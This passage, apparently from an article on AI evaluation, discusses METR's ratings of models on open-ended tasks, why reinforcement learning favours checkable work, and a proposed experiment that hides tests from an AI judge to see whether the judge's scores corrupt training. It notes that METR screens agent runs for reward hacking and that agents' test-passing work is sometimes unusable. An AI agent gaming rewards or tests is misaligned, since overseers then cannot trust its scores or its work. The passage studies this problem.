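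Models are also improving on the open-ended tasks. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can narrowly pass METR's bar and still not be worth adopting. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

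The contrast between the two kinds of task fits the worry about training. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on real work.

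None of this shows that biased judges caused the gap. Developers may have trained less on open-ended work because they lacked a good reward for it, or the work may be harder for other reasons. Models now complete some week-long tasks with checkable results, so length alone doesn't prevent success on that kind of work. But this doesn't show which rewards the developers used, because skills learned on short tasks can carry over to longer ones.

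Checkable tasks have the problem too. Before they publish a result, METR's staff search the runs they score for reward hacking, using language models, keyword searches and their own reading. METR has also found that agents perform substantially worse when graders assess the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Some work that passes its tests is therefore not good enough to use.

A developer could test the effect on training directly by using long programming tasks that already have thorough tests and hiding those tests from the judge. One copy of an agent would train only on the judge's verdicts and another only on the test results. If the judge's scores for the first copy kept rising while its pass rate on the hidden tests stopped improving, the judge would be corrupting the training. Repeating the experiment with tasks of an hour, a day and a week would show whether the gap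 appears earlier or grows wider as the work gets longer.
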